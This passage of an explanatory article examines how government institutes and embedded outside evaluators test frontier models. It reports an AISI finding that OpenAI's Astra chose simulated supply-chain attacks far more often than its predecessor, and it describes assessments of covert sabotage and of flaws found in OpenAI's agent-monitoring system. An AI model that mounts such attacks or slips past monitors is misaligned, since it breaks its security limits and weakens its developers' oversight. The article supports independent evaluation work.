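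OpenAI reported in its safety overview for Astra that the new model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. It based this on its own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Both findings can be true, because an average can improve while one kind of behaviour gets much worse. Suppose a company runs 100 scenarios, one of which allows a supply-chain attack. In the other 99, the violation rate falls from 4% to 2%. In the supply-chain scenario, it rises from 6.3% to 29.2%, the two rates from AISI. The average still falls from about 4.0% to 2.3%, so the company can truthfully report an improvement. Any company that reports a single overall figure can have this problem.

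It is unclear whether any of OpenAI's own tests had shown the supply-chain attacks. If none had, the in-house tests had a serious gap. If one had, readers could not have learned about the attacks from the overall comparison.

AISI's result also has limits, because Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers and every attack took place in a simulation. The rates show how often the model chose to attack in AISI's scenarios, and customers using the protected product would probably see attacks less often. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI's report provided an example less than three weeks later.

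### The institutes lose ground

Both governments now have more trouble doing this work or telling the public about it. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent leader. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

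Two unnamed former officials said CAISSI's staff were recently told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the staff's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press also reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support. CAISSI may still do good work in private, but outsiders can't use unpublished findings to judge a company's claims.

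AISI has more money but can't count on access to the models. It tested Astra before release, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that it had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the first Anthropic model it had not been given. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to that model.

The same thing reportedly happened on September 22, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its article. If the report is right, a government can stop an outside test even when the developer would have allowed it.

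### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the companies' main answer to these criticisms. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give some of them access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that standard, even if different people do the two kinds of work.

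OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on ITPro, the assessors' own announcements and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
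| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by inspecting models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

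Transluce's work is the most relevant to in-house testing because it will check the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and many records from earlier tests. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace but does not pay Transluce or its staff. It is less clear who pays for the work of Apollo Research, Goodfire and SecureBio.

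OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce can say whether the removals affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large exception, because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was used only internally. If Transluce found a similar problem today, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full account, but the public would not.

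Apollo Research has a different restriction: it can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential. That right is valuable because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see can discount its conclusions accordingly.

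### Is this employee-like access?

The OpenAI arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

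That last rule could do real damage, because the employee most worth hearing from may be one who saw a manager ignore a warning, and that person is unlikely to speak up if OpenAI hears about it first. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also objected that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information during an outside safety collaboration, so they have a personal stake in the matter but also know it well.

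Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams in many cases. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Some screening is reasonable because the assessors will see valuable secrets, but a company could use it to keep out its best-informed critics.

According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. This is a fair answer for a first attempt, and limited access is much better than none, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

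### Results so far

OpenAI's new arrangements are too recent to judge, but in an earlier pilot, from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

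OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI removed, although they expected future evaluations to be more open. The pilot therefore gives the public little idea of how bad the flaws were, but it is good evidence that two outsiders with deep access can take just three weeks to find flaws that a developer has missed.

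METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An Anthropic co-founder agreed with many of the conclusions but said the work was separate from the embedded evaluations. The company's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

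An outsider can also check a company's argument without repeating its tests. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems automating research and development. It later published an updated review, which it expected to match changes in the public version of Anthropic's report. METR released both reviews with an appendix on the differences. Any developer that hires a reviewer should allow the reviewer to publish both versions, so that readers can see what changed after an outside review.

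Mender's maker could easily offer its outside testers better terms than most of these. It could give them 20 working days with the release version, let any employee speak to them in private and let them publish a list of everything it refused or removed. It would still need to keep passwords, customer data and working attacks confidential, but that would not justify hiding an unfavourable conclusion.

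### What a system card can tell a reader

Most people will never see an evaluator's full report. They have to rely on the company's own system card.

| Question | Can a reader check? |
|---|---|
| Did the company test for a particular harm? | Often, if the card lists the tests. If it doesn't mention the harm, the company may have run no test or may not have published it. |
| Do the figures agree with one another? | Yes, as with Meta's inconsistent rates for Muse Spark. |
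| Did the company change the card later? | Only if it keeps a public log, as OpenAI does for Astra. |
| Did outsiders have enough time and access? | Sometimes, on the outsiders' own websites. |
| Did the graders mark the answers correctly? | Rarely, because this requires samples of the answers. |
| Did the company leave out worse results? | No |
| Would a more skilled attacker have succeeded? | No, though the hours and methods give some idea. |

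A reader can learn a lot from the first four questions. SecureBio itself disclosed the figure of four business days for its work on Astra, which NPR reported, and anyone who reads it will give the result less weight. But only someone who has seen the company's records can answer the questions about graders, missing results and stronger attackers, so the right to publish matters a great deal for embedded evaluators.

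The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 with a system card that doesn't mention any pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Readers therefore can't tell whether DeepSeek ran no tests or ran some and kept the results private. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but pointed out that somebody has to notice when a later model is.

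Even for people who distrust the company, a flawed system card is more useful than V3.2's card, which contains no safety claim for outsiders to dispute. If OpenAI claims that Astra breaks fewer rules than its predecessor, AISI can run its own scenarios and publish a result that complicates the claim.

V3.2 does have one advantage for outside testers, which is that DeepSeek published its weights. Anyone with enough computing power can examine the whole model without signing a confidentiality agreement or asking which employees they may talk to. But they can do this only after release, when people who want to misuse the model have the same weights.
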